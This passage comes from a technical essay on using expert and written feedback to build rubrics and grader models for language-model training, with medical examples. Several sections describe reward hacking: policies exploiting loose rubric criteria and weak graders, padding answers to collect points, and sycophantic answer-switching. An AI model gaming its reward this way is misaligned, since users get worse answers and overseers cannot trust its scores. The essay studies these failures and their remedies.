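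Some of that gap probably reflects medical knowledge, but some may arise because the users had typed the questions and knew what they wanted. No lay group relabelled the same pairs, so the two explanations can't be separated. The reported kappa among the three physicians is 0.47. With only two possible labels, 70% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.40, so the physicians probably had a third option, such as a tie.

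GPT-5.1 then received each question, both answers and the physicians' consensus, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and a second checked the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About 75% of rubrics needed one round, 15% two and 9% three.

#### What five minutes can buy

Lyu's team reports 632.2 hours of physician time at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80. Each example took an average of 5.4 minutes and cost $2.16, less than the $3 that Szymanski's team paid for a single expert judgement.

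Each example needed three labels and an average of 1.34 rounds of review by two physicians, or about 5.7 readings. If the total time covers all of these readings, each took an average of 57 seconds. If it covers only the rubric reviews, each took about two minutes. Reading two 300-word answers at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, not counting the time needed to read and assess the criteria.

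So the physicians must have skimmed many examples, unless the texts were very short or the hour count is incomplete. A physician who skims can spot a criterion that recommends the wrong drug, but is much less likely to notice what is missing from a list of 15 sensible items, especially when anchored by a draft. The second physician saw the first one's corrections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews.

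#### What the editing added

Lyu and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on HealthBench. They had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers that followed the physicians' rubrics, then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate them. Scores rose on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

They then trained the same model with GRPO, using different rubrics for the reward. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the responses. It agreed with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, on 87.6% of criteria.

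| Rubrics used for the reward | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | LLMEval-Med reasoning | LLMEval-Med safety | Arena-Hard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 34.9 |
| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| Generated from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 37.0 |
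| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 41.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, training with the draft rubrics gained 16.0 points and training with the physician-edited rubrics gained 17.7, so editing added 1.7. On the full benchmark, editing added 4.1 points, which is probably too much to be explained by the choice of questions. But the table has only one score for each variant, and another training run might give a different gap.

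Lyu and colleagues say that physician supervision makes safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Their safety scores don't support this, since the model trained on unedited drafts scored higher, at 85.3 against 81.7. But the difference is too small to show that editing made the model less safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 677 questions in five categories from *LLMEval-Med*, a mostly Chinese medical benchmark. The safety percentages fit a subset of 109 questions, in which case the difference would be 93 acceptable answers against 89. The 6.9-point gain in reasoning is about as uncertain, since it amounts to roughly seven questions out of 102.

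#### What the comparison leaves out

All the trained models depended on physicians, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts after seeing which answer the physicians preferred. The 16 points in the table therefore can't be credited to GPT-5.1 alone, and the 1.7 points measure only what expert editing added after the relabelling.

The 16 points can't be credited to the physicians either, because a rubric that GPT-5.1 wrote from the users' labels, or from no labels at all, might have worked nearly as well. GPT-5.1 can presumably identify the risk of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, and would probably include a warning in the rubric even if the label favoured the reassuring answer. If so, correcting a label matters less for a rubric than for DPO, where a wrong label directly trains the policy towards the wrong answer. Training one model on rubrics drafted from user labels and another on rubrics drafted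 without labels would settle this without more physician time.

HealthBench is also a favourable test for this method. It scores answers against physicians' criteria, so a model that has learned what physicians tend to list will do well, whether or not its advice is better in other ways. The same caveat applies to the headline result, in which a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 33.4 on HealthBench-Hard after this training, above OpenAI's o3 at 31.6. On LLMEval-Med's reasoning questions, the model still scored below o3, at 59.8 against 63.8.

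Arena-Hard-v2, an automatic test on general questions, depends less on physicians' criteria. Physician-edited rubrics also did better than the drafts on this test, by 4.8 points on the hard prompts. I think editing helped a little, but nobody has yet measured what the physicians added overall.

### Reusing criteria as principles

Editing one rubric improves the reward on one question. Lyu and colleagues noticed that physicians kept making similar corrections, so they condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles.

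They first worked with the physicians to devise a scheme that sorts questions by urgency, how much information is missing, whether the user is a professional, and which of 21 types of task is involved. GPT-5.1 assigned each rubric to the categories it reflected. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria, and GPT-5.1 summarized each group in one sentence, shrinking the list by a factor of about 60 per round. The physicians then edited the results until they agreed.

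For a new question, GPT-5.1 first classifies the question. It might classify the warfarin question as a layperson's question about medication safety with some details missing. It then looks up the principles for those categories, 22.9 on average, and turns them into criteria for that question.

On the original 7,034 questions, these rubrics did about as well as the physician-edited ones, at 24.4 against 22.9 on HealthBench-Hard and 51.1 against 51.0 overall. Adding 16,872 questions, whose rubrics no physician edited, raised the scores to 27.2 and 52.9. Editing those rubrics at $2.16 each would have cost about $36,000.

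Expert time probably has the most effect when spent on these reused principles. Each applies to an average of about 3,200 of the new questions (16,872 × 22.9 / 119). A physician who spends ten minutes improving one principle affects thousands of rewards, but in the same time she could cover only about two individual rubrics. A mistake in a principle also affects thousands of rewards, so each principle deserves much more than a minute's attention.

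The gain may have come from the extra 16,872 questions and not from the principles, because Lyu and colleagues didn't train a model on GPT-5.1's unaided drafts for those questions. In a separate test that used the same amount of compute for every run, the HealthBench-Hard score kept rising as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains up to 5,000. The reported $15,172.80 seems to cover only the individual rubrics, not the physicians' work on the classification and the principles.

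*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones. Used as a reward, these did better than both generic criteria and the rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and nearly as well as the physicians' own rubrics. They also gave the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark whose criteria come from a different source, so the gain doesn't come only from matching HealthBench.

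The reusable criteria have to fit the question. In Health-SCORE, a language model first picks the relevant ones, and without this step the score of an 8-billion-parameter model on health-data tasks fell from 0.345 to 0.051. A policy that has to satisfy all 29 criteria loses points for leaving out things the user didn't ask for.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracted criteria from general preference pairs in small batches and stopped after 70 pairs, 1.5% of the dataset, because further criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. This is encouraging for a developer with 200 expert pairs, but general preferences are an easy case. Seventy pairs may be enough to find a principle like "mention dangerous interactions", but they are unlikely to cover the long list of drugs that interact with warfarin.

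The principle doesn't contain that list either, so GPT-5.1 has to supply the fact that ibuprofen is on it when it writes the criteria for a new question. Principles therefore mainly convey experts' priorities. The facts still come from the model that writes the rubric, which may well miss details. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones and found that the model-written ones captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained clinical criteria. A recent change in dosing guidance may be missing from the model's training data, so the pharmacist still has to write that criterion herself.

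### How a policy exploits loose criteria

A rubric score is a proxy reward, so over-optimization is a risk here too. Mahmoud's team distinguished two ways it happens. The grader may give points for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that a bad answer scores well even when it is graded correctly.

To study grader errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the grader's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria for which all three models rejected the credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

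The weak grader's score kept rising, but on HealthBench the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Lyu's runs typically stopped improving within 20 steps, and stopping that early may have prevented the same problem.

The grader errors fell into three groups of similar size. Applied to the warfarin rubric, they would look like this:

| Loose criterion | Answer that wrongly gets the points | Tighter version |
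|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and suggests what to do instead | Gives the warning and stops there | Two criteria with separate points |
| Explains the bleeding risk | "Be careful with this combination" | States that the combination can cause serious bleeding |
| Describes the warning signs | Lists common side effects of ibuprofen | Names at least two signs of bleeding, such as black stools |

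The first row shows the most common kind. In about a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the grader gave full credit to a response with only one.

More precise wording doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

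A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. This makes saying more the easiest way to earn points, and longer answers contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the judges were language models, whose scores may themselves depend on length. The training rubrics also came from an automated pipeline, though HealthBench's physician-written criteria likewise put most of their weight (76%) on things to include. ClinAlign asked GPT-5.1 only for criteria in positive form.

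Some remedies need no expert. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on one template that satisfies all of it. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks model-written rubrics for exploitable defects before training begins. Mahmoud's team also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. When that likelihood stops rising, the policy has probably stopped improving, even if its reward is still going up.

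Penalties are harder to automate. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written penalty criteria from their rubrics, the score didn't change. They suggest that writing good penalties means anticipating a model's most serious mistakes, which often takes human expertise. The pharmacist would have less to anticipate if the developer trained the model briefly and showed her the highest-scoring answers. If one warned about ibuprofen, explained the bleeding risk and then recommended naproxen, she would know which penalty to add.

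## Teaching a grader model from written expert feedback

Adding a penalty for naproxen closes one gap in the pharmacist's rubric, but training may soon expose another. The developer can keep asking her for comments during training and use each batch to correct the grader model. Because she explains in her own words what is wrong with an answer, the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which criteria the rubric will need.

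### Training in rounds

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a loop of this kind:

1. Train the policy for a while, using the grader's scores as the proxy reward.
2. Have the expert score a small sample of the new answers. If her scores have clearly fallen, stop, because the policy is now over-optimizing. Otherwise go back to step 1.
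3. Ask her to write critiques of answers from the current policy.
4. Update the grader with the critiques, either by rewriting its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
5. Resume training with the updated grader.

Researchers have collected human preferences in rounds since at least 2017, and they have also used written feedback before. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) fine-tuned an open-weight model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a similar idea for summarization and programming. The loop above instead gives the feedback to the grader, which can then score any number of answers that the expert never reads.

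The critiques have to cover the kinds of answers the policy currently produces. Early in training, answers to the warfarin question differ mainly in whether they warn against ibuprofen, so the pharmacist comments on that. A few hundred steps later, nearly every answer contains the warning, and the top-scoring ones might differ from the rest by listing ten alarming symptoms. Her early comments don't mention such lists, so the grader hasn't been trained to mark them down.

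Ye and Benton checked this by training a fresh policy with each of the graders from three successive rounds. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original model's. On answers the policy gave after several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with her better. The graders from rounds two and three led to the full gain that training directly on expert scores achieves, while the first, which had seen only the original model's answers, did not. The later graders had also learned from more critiques in total, but if that explained the difference, they should have been better on the early answers too.

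### Two tasks with a language model as the expert

In both experiments, the "expert" was a stronger language model. This let the researchers collect far more feedback than any person could give and find out what unlimited expert feedback would achieve.

In the first case, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a critique of each story and scored it out of 100. In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued and scored. The roughly 360 proposals came from two research training programmes. In both cases, the grader and the policy started as the same model.

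To compare methods, Ye and Benton used a measure called performance gap recovered:

(score with this method − starting score) / (score after direct training on expert scores − starting score)

Direct training on expert scores raised story scores by 39 points and plan scores by 18. A method that recovers 80% of the gap on stories raises their score by about 31 points. A method could recover more than 100%, because the researchers stopped direct training by hand, as the policy's outputs eventually became too repetitive.

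| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a grader that nobody corrects | 8% | 39% |
| Improve the policy's instructions, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Correct the grader's prompt with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tune the grader on a smaller set of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
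| Fine-tune the grader on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The uncorrected grader in the first row had the same written instructions as the expert. It was still a poor substitute on stories, so the instructions alone didn't convey the expert's judgement.

#### Correcting the grader's prompt

In the rubric method, the expert model looked at ten stories that it and the grader had both graded, then wrote a rubric to bring the grader's scores closer to its own. The researchers produced 20 rubrics this way, tested each one, and averaged the scores from the best three.

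The first correction helped on stories, but later ones added little. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has optimized against a grader, changing the prompt no longer shifts the grader's judgement enough. Showing the grader five examples of expert grading worked worse than rubrics, because the policy learned to exploit the grader sooner.

On research plans, the rubrics did not help. They recovered about 35%, while the uncorrected grader recovered 39%. Describing the result as "thirty times fewer expert samples" is therefore misleading, since a developer could do just as well without the rubrics. Haiku 4.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, and its training may already have covered most of what the rubrics contained.

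#### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning worked much better. For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 in each later round. A version with three times as many gradings did no better, closing about 80% of the gap, apparently because training became unstable in later rounds. The largest version started with 20,000, added 10,000 per round, and closed the whole gap. For research plans, 3,000 at the start and 1,500 per round were enough.

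Fine-tuning a grader requires a large first batch of expert gradings, because training on only a few made the story grader agree with the expert less than before. Agreement improved only with more samples and several passes through them. A developer with 200 critiques from pharmacists could easily make a grader worse by fine-tuning it on them.

### What the critiques contributed

Opus produced both a critique and a score, and a human expert might prefer to give only one of them. To see whether critiques were enough, Ye and Benton used a technique called context distillation. Applied to the warfarin question, it would work like this:

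1. Show the grader an answer together with the pharmacist's comment, "naproxen is just as risky with warfarin", and ask it to grade the answer.
2. Throw away any grading that refers to the comment.
3. Fine-tune the grader to write the remaining gradings when it sees only the answer.

The grader learns to notice the naproxen problem without the hint. On stories, this recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the hint included the expert's score. That suits human experts, who use rating scales differently but can usually explain what is wrong. But Opus writes long, careful critiques from which the score is probably easy to guess, and a pharmacist's hurried "too wordy, otherwise fine" gives the grader much less information.

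A grader trained on scores without critiques did badly, even with as many samples as the largest version above. The policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but the policy soon exploited it again.

The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Writing the reasoning may itself make a grader harder to exploit, so the comparison doesn't establish that critiques contain much more information than scores. A fairer comparison would have all the graders reason in writing and vary only the feedback they learn from.

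#### Choosing which answers the expert sees

Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative examples for the grader's prompt. From a pool of about 100 answers, they picked either those the grader scored most inconsistently over ten attempts or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better grader than random selection. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did on average, so effort is better spent writing and testing several rubrics.

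This result covers only prompts with five to ten examples on a single type of task. The researchers didn't test clever selection for fine-tuning. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier calculation about concentrating pharmacists' labels on painkillers and blood thinners, because that gain came from choosing a subject on which the crowd was known to be wrong.

Matching examples to the task made some difference. When each story topic had its own two graded examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 expert samples. The same approach did not help Haiku 4.5.

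### Predicting whether a grader will help

Full training runs are expensive, so a developer wants to know beforehand whether a grader is good enough. A useful clue is whether it agrees with the expert about which answers to the same prompt are better than average.

In GRPO, the gap between an answer's score and the average for its prompt is called the answer's advantage. For a small training step of size η, an answer's probability π changes by roughly

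Δπ = η · π · A_grader

where A_grader is the answer's advantage according to the grader. The average expert score changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the expert's score for that answer. Since the grader's advantages average to zero, subtracting the expert's average score makes no difference, which leaves

change in average expert score = η · average of (A_grader × A_expert)

The expert's average therefore rises if the two sets of advantages tend to have the same sign. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, and η is 0.01:

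| Answer | Pharmacist's score | Grader's score | Grader's advantage | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | +10 | 27.5% |
| B | 60 | 80 | +20 | 30.0% |
| C | 40 | 50 | −10 | 22.5% |
| D | 20 | 40 | −20 | 20.0% |

The grader wrongly ranks B above A, but the average of the pharmacist's scores still rises from 50 to 53. If the grader had scored the answers 60, 50, 40 and 90, a step of the same size would have lowered that average to 48, because the worst answer would have become the most likely one.

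Dividing the average product by the spread of both sets of advantages gives a correlation between −1 and 1. It is 0.85 for the scores in the table and −0.48 for the other set. Ye and Benton calculate it separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If the grader and the expert both gave higher scores to stories about the sea, a correlation over all answers at once would be high even if the grader couldn't distinguish good sea stories from bad ones, which it needs to do for training.

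#### Why measuring it takes about 1,000 samples

An estimated correlation has a standard error of very roughly (1 − ρ²) / √n, where ρ is the true correlation and n is the number of answers. If ρ is 0.5, 100 expert-scored answers give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.65, and 1,000 answers narrow it to about 0.45 to 0.55. The candidate prompts in the story experiment differed by around 0.1, so 100 answers wouldn't reliably separate a good prompt from an average one. Allowing for differences between prompts as well, the researchers estimate that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 samples.

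The rubric experiments used most of their expert samples for measurement. Each rubric drew on only ten graded stories, but comparing the rubrics took 800, and each check for over-optimization took 100 more. The same 800 scores can be used to compare any number of rubrics. A human expert could also skip the written critiques for these stories, since the correlation only needs scores.

#### When the prediction fails

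The calculation assumes a small step and covers only answers that the policy already writes. Ye and Benton found that it was usually too optimistic. It mostly predicted gains even while the expert's score was falling, and when it predicted a fall, the actual fall could be much larger. They suspect the cause is sudden failures, such as incoherent, invented or extremely long text, which can sharply lower a policy's scores within a few steps.

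The correlation is good for choosing between two rubrics written in the same way, because the better-correlated rubrics usually led to better policies. It can't replace regular expert checks during training, because it falls as the policy changes, and the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive.

### How few is "few"?

The rubric experiment on stories used about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training, so direct training must have used around 150,000. By the same arithmetic, recovering 80% of the gap took about 7,500 samples and closing it took about 50,000.

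If a human editor needs ten minutes to read a 1,000-word story and write a useful critique, 7,500 critiques take 1,250 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Closing the gap completely would take more than four years. At three minutes per shorter, warfarin-style answer, 7,500 critiques take 375 hours, less than the 632 hours ClinAlign's physicians spent on labels and rubrics. A company could afford this, but 7,500 critiques is far more than the 200 labels in the running example.

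The loop also has to wait for the experts. If ten editors write 1,500 critiques at ten minutes each, a round takes each editor 25 hours. Meanwhile, training either pauses or continues with a grader that the policy may already be exploiting.

Using a language model as the expert probably makes the results look better than they would with people. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but this measures only one judge's inconsistency. Pharmacists also disagree with each other, sometimes about what a good answer is, and a grader trained on all their critiques would have to learn from contradictory advice. The grader was also a language model, which may make the expert's preferences easier to learn. Opus scored the final stories too, so a recovered gap of 100% means only that Opus scored them as highly as stories from direct training.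 Human readers might rate them differently.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random seed could give noticeably different results. The difference between 8% and 80% is much too large to be explained by the seed, but I wouldn't read anything into the difference between 35% and 39%. Their story experiments also had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so over-optimization might set in later for a developer who uses such a penalty.

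### Critiques written by people

Two teams have trained graders on critiques by human annotators. Neither repeats the full loop, because the critiques come from HelpSteer3, an existing public dataset, rather than from experts reading the policy's latest answers. But both let the grader reason in writing with and without the critiques, which Ye and Benton didn't do in their score-only test.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with graders that write a critique and then choose between two answers. Such a grader can pick the right answer by luck, and ordinary training then rewards it even if its critique was poor. The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones and counted a critique as flawed if it missed the human's main points. By that measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7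 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique, though some of these critiques may have raised different but valid objections.

Their solution is to give the grader a bonus when it chooses correctly and its critique makes the same main points as the human's. Without the bonus, a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong choice earns 0. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicts the bonus. This model stayed accurate when the researchers kept retraining it on the grader's latest critiques, and got steadily worse when they didn't. This result, which uses feedback from people, shows the same need for current outputs that Ye and Benton found.

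Without the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter grader's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 61.6%. Wang and colleagues then trained one policy with each kind of grader. Four language models compared the two policies' responses to a set of difficult general prompts. They preferred the policy whose grader had learned from critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%.

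Another team found a much smaller benefit from the same method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reran it with two different models and compared it with training on correct choices alone. They also tested a method of their own:

| Training for the grader | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
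| Bonus for matching human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The rerun was done by a team with a competing method, which had little reason to tune this one carefully, and it used 60,000 preference pairs where the original used 164,000. Still, a gain of 0.4 points on one model and a loss of 0.2 on the other suggest that the bonus is fragile.

EnGRICH gets more out of each critique. A helper model learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then checks the grader's critique against the list. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

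2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A grader with two matches, one omission and one error scores 4/7, or 0.57. An error counts twice as much as an omission, so the grader can't raise its score by guessing at every point. If all of the grader's attempts at a pair pick the wrong answer, the helper shows it which points it missed, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again.

The most useful experiment on the value of critiques kept all 60,000 preference labels fixed and varied only how many pairs came with a human critique: none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. The grader became more accurate and wrote better critiques as that number rose, and some of the benefit appeared at the smaller sizes. Keeping the labels fixed makes this better evidence than the score-only comparison on stories.

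The effect on a policy was smaller. On difficult general prompts, the policy scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 after training with a grader that had learned only from correct choices, and 21.4 after training with EnGRICH's grader. The simpler grader therefore provided nearly two-thirds of the gain from EnGRICH's grader. On a test of following precise instructions, however, the simpler grader lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7, while EnGRICH's raised it to 87.1.

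Neither team compared critiques from specialists with critiques from other people, so these results support written feedback in general more than expert feedback. The teaching assistants in Woodrow's study corrected a model repeatedly as part of their normal work, which suggests that experts can sustain this kind of feedback. But their corrections trained the policy directly, not a grader. A proper test of the story results would have professional editors write the critiques and a separate group of editors judge the final stories.

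### A human-verified set that guides AI labelling

Human judgements can also guide AI labellers without written critiques. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs to help select and label 26 million, so people checked under 2% of the data. The annotators, fewer than 20 trained staff and some of the researchers, were not subject experts. They worked for about nine months.

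The main stage ran for eight rounds:

1. People verify some pairs, and a reward model trains on other pairs that AI models have labelled.
2. The developer tests the reward model on the human-verified pairs and notes where it is wrong or unsure.
3. For each of these, a search finds up to eight similar pairs that nobody has verified.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples, and the majority decides.

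Two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs, then filtered tens of millions more pairs without further human help.

This resembles the critique loop in that each round targets the current model's mistakes, but it doesn't involve a policy. The developer finds the mistakes on a fixed collection of public preference pairs, and so never sees the odd answers that a policy learns to write when it trains against the reward model. The result is a broad reward model to start from, but a developer who trains a policy against it for long would still need an expert to look at the policy's answers.

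In a single-round test, filtering by AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Putting similar human-verified pairs in the AI labellers' prompts added 0.9. This is consistent with the null result on choosing examples for stories, because all the stories there shared one set of examples, while each pair here got its own.

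The gap grew over the eight rounds. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the team also reversed labels that looked wrong and kept those pairs. Without human guidance, it ended between 74 and 75 either way.

How much the annotators' labels improved the reward model depended on how they worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between test batches. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. Also letting them use search engines and AI assistants, under strict rules, raised it to 3.2 points.

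Stronger AI labellers may have narrowed the gap since. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined all the project's language models into one panel of judges, which averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model. The panel included strong models that were added only near the end of the project, and the team couldn't afford to label everything with the best models available. A developer should repeat the AI-only comparison with a current model before paying for hundreds of thousands of human checks.

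## Testing what the expert labels changed

Suppose the developer tunes the chatbot on the pharmacists' 200 pairs, and it then warns about ibuprofen more often. The pharmacists' knowledge might explain the change, but so might extra training on medical text or a shift toward shorter answers. To find out, the developer can train several copies of the same model on the same pairs, changing only the labels.

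### Five versions of one model

Every version starts from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The four that get further training use the same 200 pairs, settings and number of steps.

| Version | Labels on the 200 pairs | What the expert version's lead over it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | None (the starting model) | The whole effect of the extra training |
| Shuffled | The pharmacists' labels, reassigned at random | The information in the labels, without the effect of extra training on these texts |
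| Crowd | Crowd workers' labels | The difference between expert and crowd judgement |
| Model | A grader model's labels | What the pharmacists add to a much cheaper source |
| Expert | The pharmacists' labels | |

All annotators should choose between the same two answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen answer affects the result far more than the gap in quality between the two answers. If only the pharmacists may rewrite answers, the model trained on their feedback could win because it trained on better text.

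The comparison with the crowd version is the most important and probably the closest. If crowd and expert labels differ on 9% of pairs, the two versions share 182 of 200 labels. Choosing subjects on which the pilot found reversals makes a difference easier to detect. Each pair needs the same number of annotators in both versions, because a label from two pharmacists is less noisy than one from a single crowd worker.

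Grader models agree slightly more with the crowd than with experts, so the version trained on their labels may end up close to the version trained on crowd labels. The ClinAlign study had no version without physicians' labels, so it couldn't measure the full contribution of those labels.

#### Why the shuffled version is necessary

Models can improve even when their rewards are random, so an improvement is weak evidence that the expert labels contained useful information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average. Because the gain can differ between checkpoints, a random-reward result from another checkpoint can't replace a run with the expert labels shuffled.

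The way the developer shuffles the labels determines what the comparison rules out. Suppose the pharmacists chose the shorter answer in 70% of pairs. Shuffling the "A" and "B" labels removes that preference as well as the pharmacists' knowledge of pharmacology. If the developer instead labels each winner "shorter" or "longer" and shuffles those labels, they still favour the shorter answer in 70% of pairs. If the model trained on them then does worse than the model trained on the real labels, a general preference for brevity can't explain the difference. About 58% of the shuffled labels (0.7² + 0.3²) will still match the pharmacists', so this comparison understates the value of the real ones.

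*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) recommends shuffling the real rubric scores among answers to the same prompt instead of replacing them with random numbers, which would have a different spread and fewer ties.

Real preferences can beat a single shuffle by luck. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared the real preferences with ten random reassignments of the preference weights in each of four combinations of model and dataset. The real preferences produced a larger gain than all ten in every combination. Uninformative preferences would beat ten shuffles about 9% of the time in one combination and, if the four are independent, about once in 15,000 attempts in all four.

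Random errors are also much less harmful than consistent ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), reversing 10% of labels at random lowered a DPO model's accuracy at ordering answers from 63.3% to 62.3%. Reversing 10% according to answer length lowered it to 51.7%, which is worse than the 57.0% that resulted from reversing 40% at random. The shuffled version is therefore a poor guide to the harm done by crowd workers who consistently prefer long answers.

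The developer could also train a version of the model with every expert label reversed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used reversed labels to study how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The starting model did so 12% of the time. Training on the original labels raised this to 35%, and training on the reversed labels lowered it to 0.6%. Both versions used the same prompts and answers, so the labels must have caused the difference.

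### Repeated runs and growing label sets

The result of a training run also depends on its random seed, which sets the order of the data and other arbitrary choices. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. On the part of the test that involves ties, scores varied nine times as much across the different seeds as across the runs with the same seed.

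Side effects, such as changes in answer length, can vary more from seed to seed than accuracy does. Across three seeds in *QLPO* (2026), one model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while its average answer length had a mean of 9,256 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,076. A developer who trains each version only once could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the expert labels.

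The developer should use the same seeds for every version and compare the results seed by seed. The method proposed in *Learning Where It Matters* beat a rival by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three seeds. The average gain is 3.1 points (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.7), so three seeds can be enough to detect a gain but not to measure its size precisely. Reinforcement learning may need more seeds than DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that GRPO adds randomness because the model writes new answers during training.

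Training on 50, 200 and 800 pairs shows how the effect grows with the number of labels. Each smaller set should be a random subset of the next larger one, because the choice of pairs can matter more than their number. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), training on a selected 10% of human-labelled prompts worked better than training on all of them.

The curve also shows the leverage of expert labels, meaning how much each one changes the result compared with the same effort spent on other labels. Suppose 200 expert pairs raise the share of safe answers by six points, and it takes 800 crowd pairs to do the same. Each expert pair is then worth four crowd pairs, so the pharmacists are the better buy if each of their pairs costs less than four times as much as a crowd pair. If the crowd's curve levels off at a gain of two points, no number of crowd pairs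 can replace the pharmacists' labels.

Four kinds of label, three sizes and three seeds make 36 training runs, which is too many for experts to judge them all. A grader model whose judgements agreed well with pharmacists' in the pilot can score most of the runs, and the experts can compare the most important versions.

### Experts who gave no training labels

New pharmacists should judge the final comparison. Those who labelled the training pairs may prefer the tuned model's answers just because those answers match their own habits, which new pharmacists are less likely to share. The new pharmacists should judge blind, with the answers in random order, and rate correctness separately from overall quality.

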